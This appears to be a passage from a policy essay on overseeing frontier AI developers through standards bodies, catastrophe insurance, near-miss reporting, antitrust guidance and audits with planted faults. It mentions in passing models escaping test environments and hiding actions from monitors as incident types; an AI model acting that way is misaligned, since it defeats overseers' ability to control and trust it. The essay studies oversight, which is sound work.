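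An industry standards body could share the work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private organization, which a federal agency oversees, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI body with similar powers and oversight would resemble INPO, while one that only published good practices for members to adopt would be closer to Responsible Care. The leading companies might also write tests that suit themselves and burden newcomers, as Stigler would predict, which is another reason for a public agency to approve the rules.

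Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies should test one another's models before release. INPO's teams also include staff from other companies, but in INPO's early years most electricity companies had regional monopolies and little reason to harm each other. AI developers compete directly, so a rival would have a strong motive to find faults, which is useful, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets. Its findings would be more credible if a neutral evaluator could reproduce them.

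### What an insurer can and can't do

An insurer that pays for accidents has its own reason to find out which customers are careful. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Fair insurance would cost it $100 million a year. If a $20 million safeguard cut the chance to 0.6 per cent, and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall by $40 million and the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference, the premium would stay the same, and insurance would remove much of the developer's reason to be careful.

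Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, inspected customers and paid for research. At other times they have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout expects insurance to work best where the market and the courts give a company too little reason to prevent a rare disaster, most clearly when the company couldn't pay for the harm it might do.

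Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't think ordinary insurance would be enough for frontier developers. Trout proposes a legal requirement to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a single mutual insurer owned by the developers. Developers couldn't satisfy the law by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Because every member would pay for any member's carelessness, they would have a reason to inspect one another, as the owners of nuclear plants do. A single insurer also couldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival.

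The size of a possible catastrophe limits what liability and insurance can achieve. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, and an insurer with $50 billion can cover only another twentieth. Both would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Nuclear insurers partly avoid this problem by relying on INPO's inspections, so an AI insurer would probably need good inspectors before it could reward good behaviour.

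### Sharing near misses between rivals

AI developers have fewer ways than airlines to learn from one another's near misses. The state reporting requirements don't cover most near misses, and a state may use a company's own findings against it, as California did in its lawsuit against OpenAI. U.S. airlines can report honest mistakes in exchange for some protection, and an AI reporting program could offer the same without protecting reckless conduct.

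Anonymity would be harder to maintain among AI developers than among airlines. The aviation pool had 46 airlines in 2018, so a reader could seldom tell which one had reported a problem, but there are only half a dozen leading AI developers, and a description of the model might be enough to identify its maker. Some AI developers also advertise their safety, which airlines rarely do, so those developers would give up a selling point by helping a rival become safer.

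Antitrust law may discourage sharing too. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty about this law can stop companies from cooperating even when a court would probably approve. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though commercial secrecy would explain the restriction equally well.

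The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint safety research against any harm to competition. An agreement to stop developing a model if it shows a dangerous capability is much riskier, because it restricts what the companies produce, as the airlines' agreements to cut flights did. Felstead recommends that regulators issue new guidance, since they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Congress could also pass a law like the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Developers could avoid much of the risk by reporting to a government agency that passed on the lessons, much as the FAA helps airlines share theirs.

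### Testing the inspectors

Inspectors of AI developers will get little feedback from the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Suppose each of six developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. An inspector who approved all six without looking would see no catastrophe in 94 years out of 100, so a clean record doesn't show whether an inspector is careful or useless. A false alarm may be just as hard to recognize, because nobody can show what would have happened without it.

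Aviation faced a milder version of this problem. As accidents became less frequent, the industry and the government turned to data on hazards that had not yet caused one, according to MITRE, the research organization that analyses the airlines' pooled data. AI developers already see some equivalent incidents, such as a model escaping a test environment or hiding its actions from a monitor. How often these incidents happen and how quickly a company notices them can show whether its precautions are improving. But the figures are useful only if companies report them consistently, and a company that looks harder will at first seem to have more incidents.

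A regulator can also test inspectors. Duflo and her colleagues cite a theoretical argument that an employer should sometimes change the facts at random and see whether the monitor reports the change. For AI, a regulator could have a developer secretly disable a safeguard in a closed test system, or train a model with a deliberately hidden fault, and then send in the auditors. Within weeks, the regulator would know how many of the faults the auditors had found, and it could base part of their pay on the result, as Gujarat paid its auditors for accuracy.
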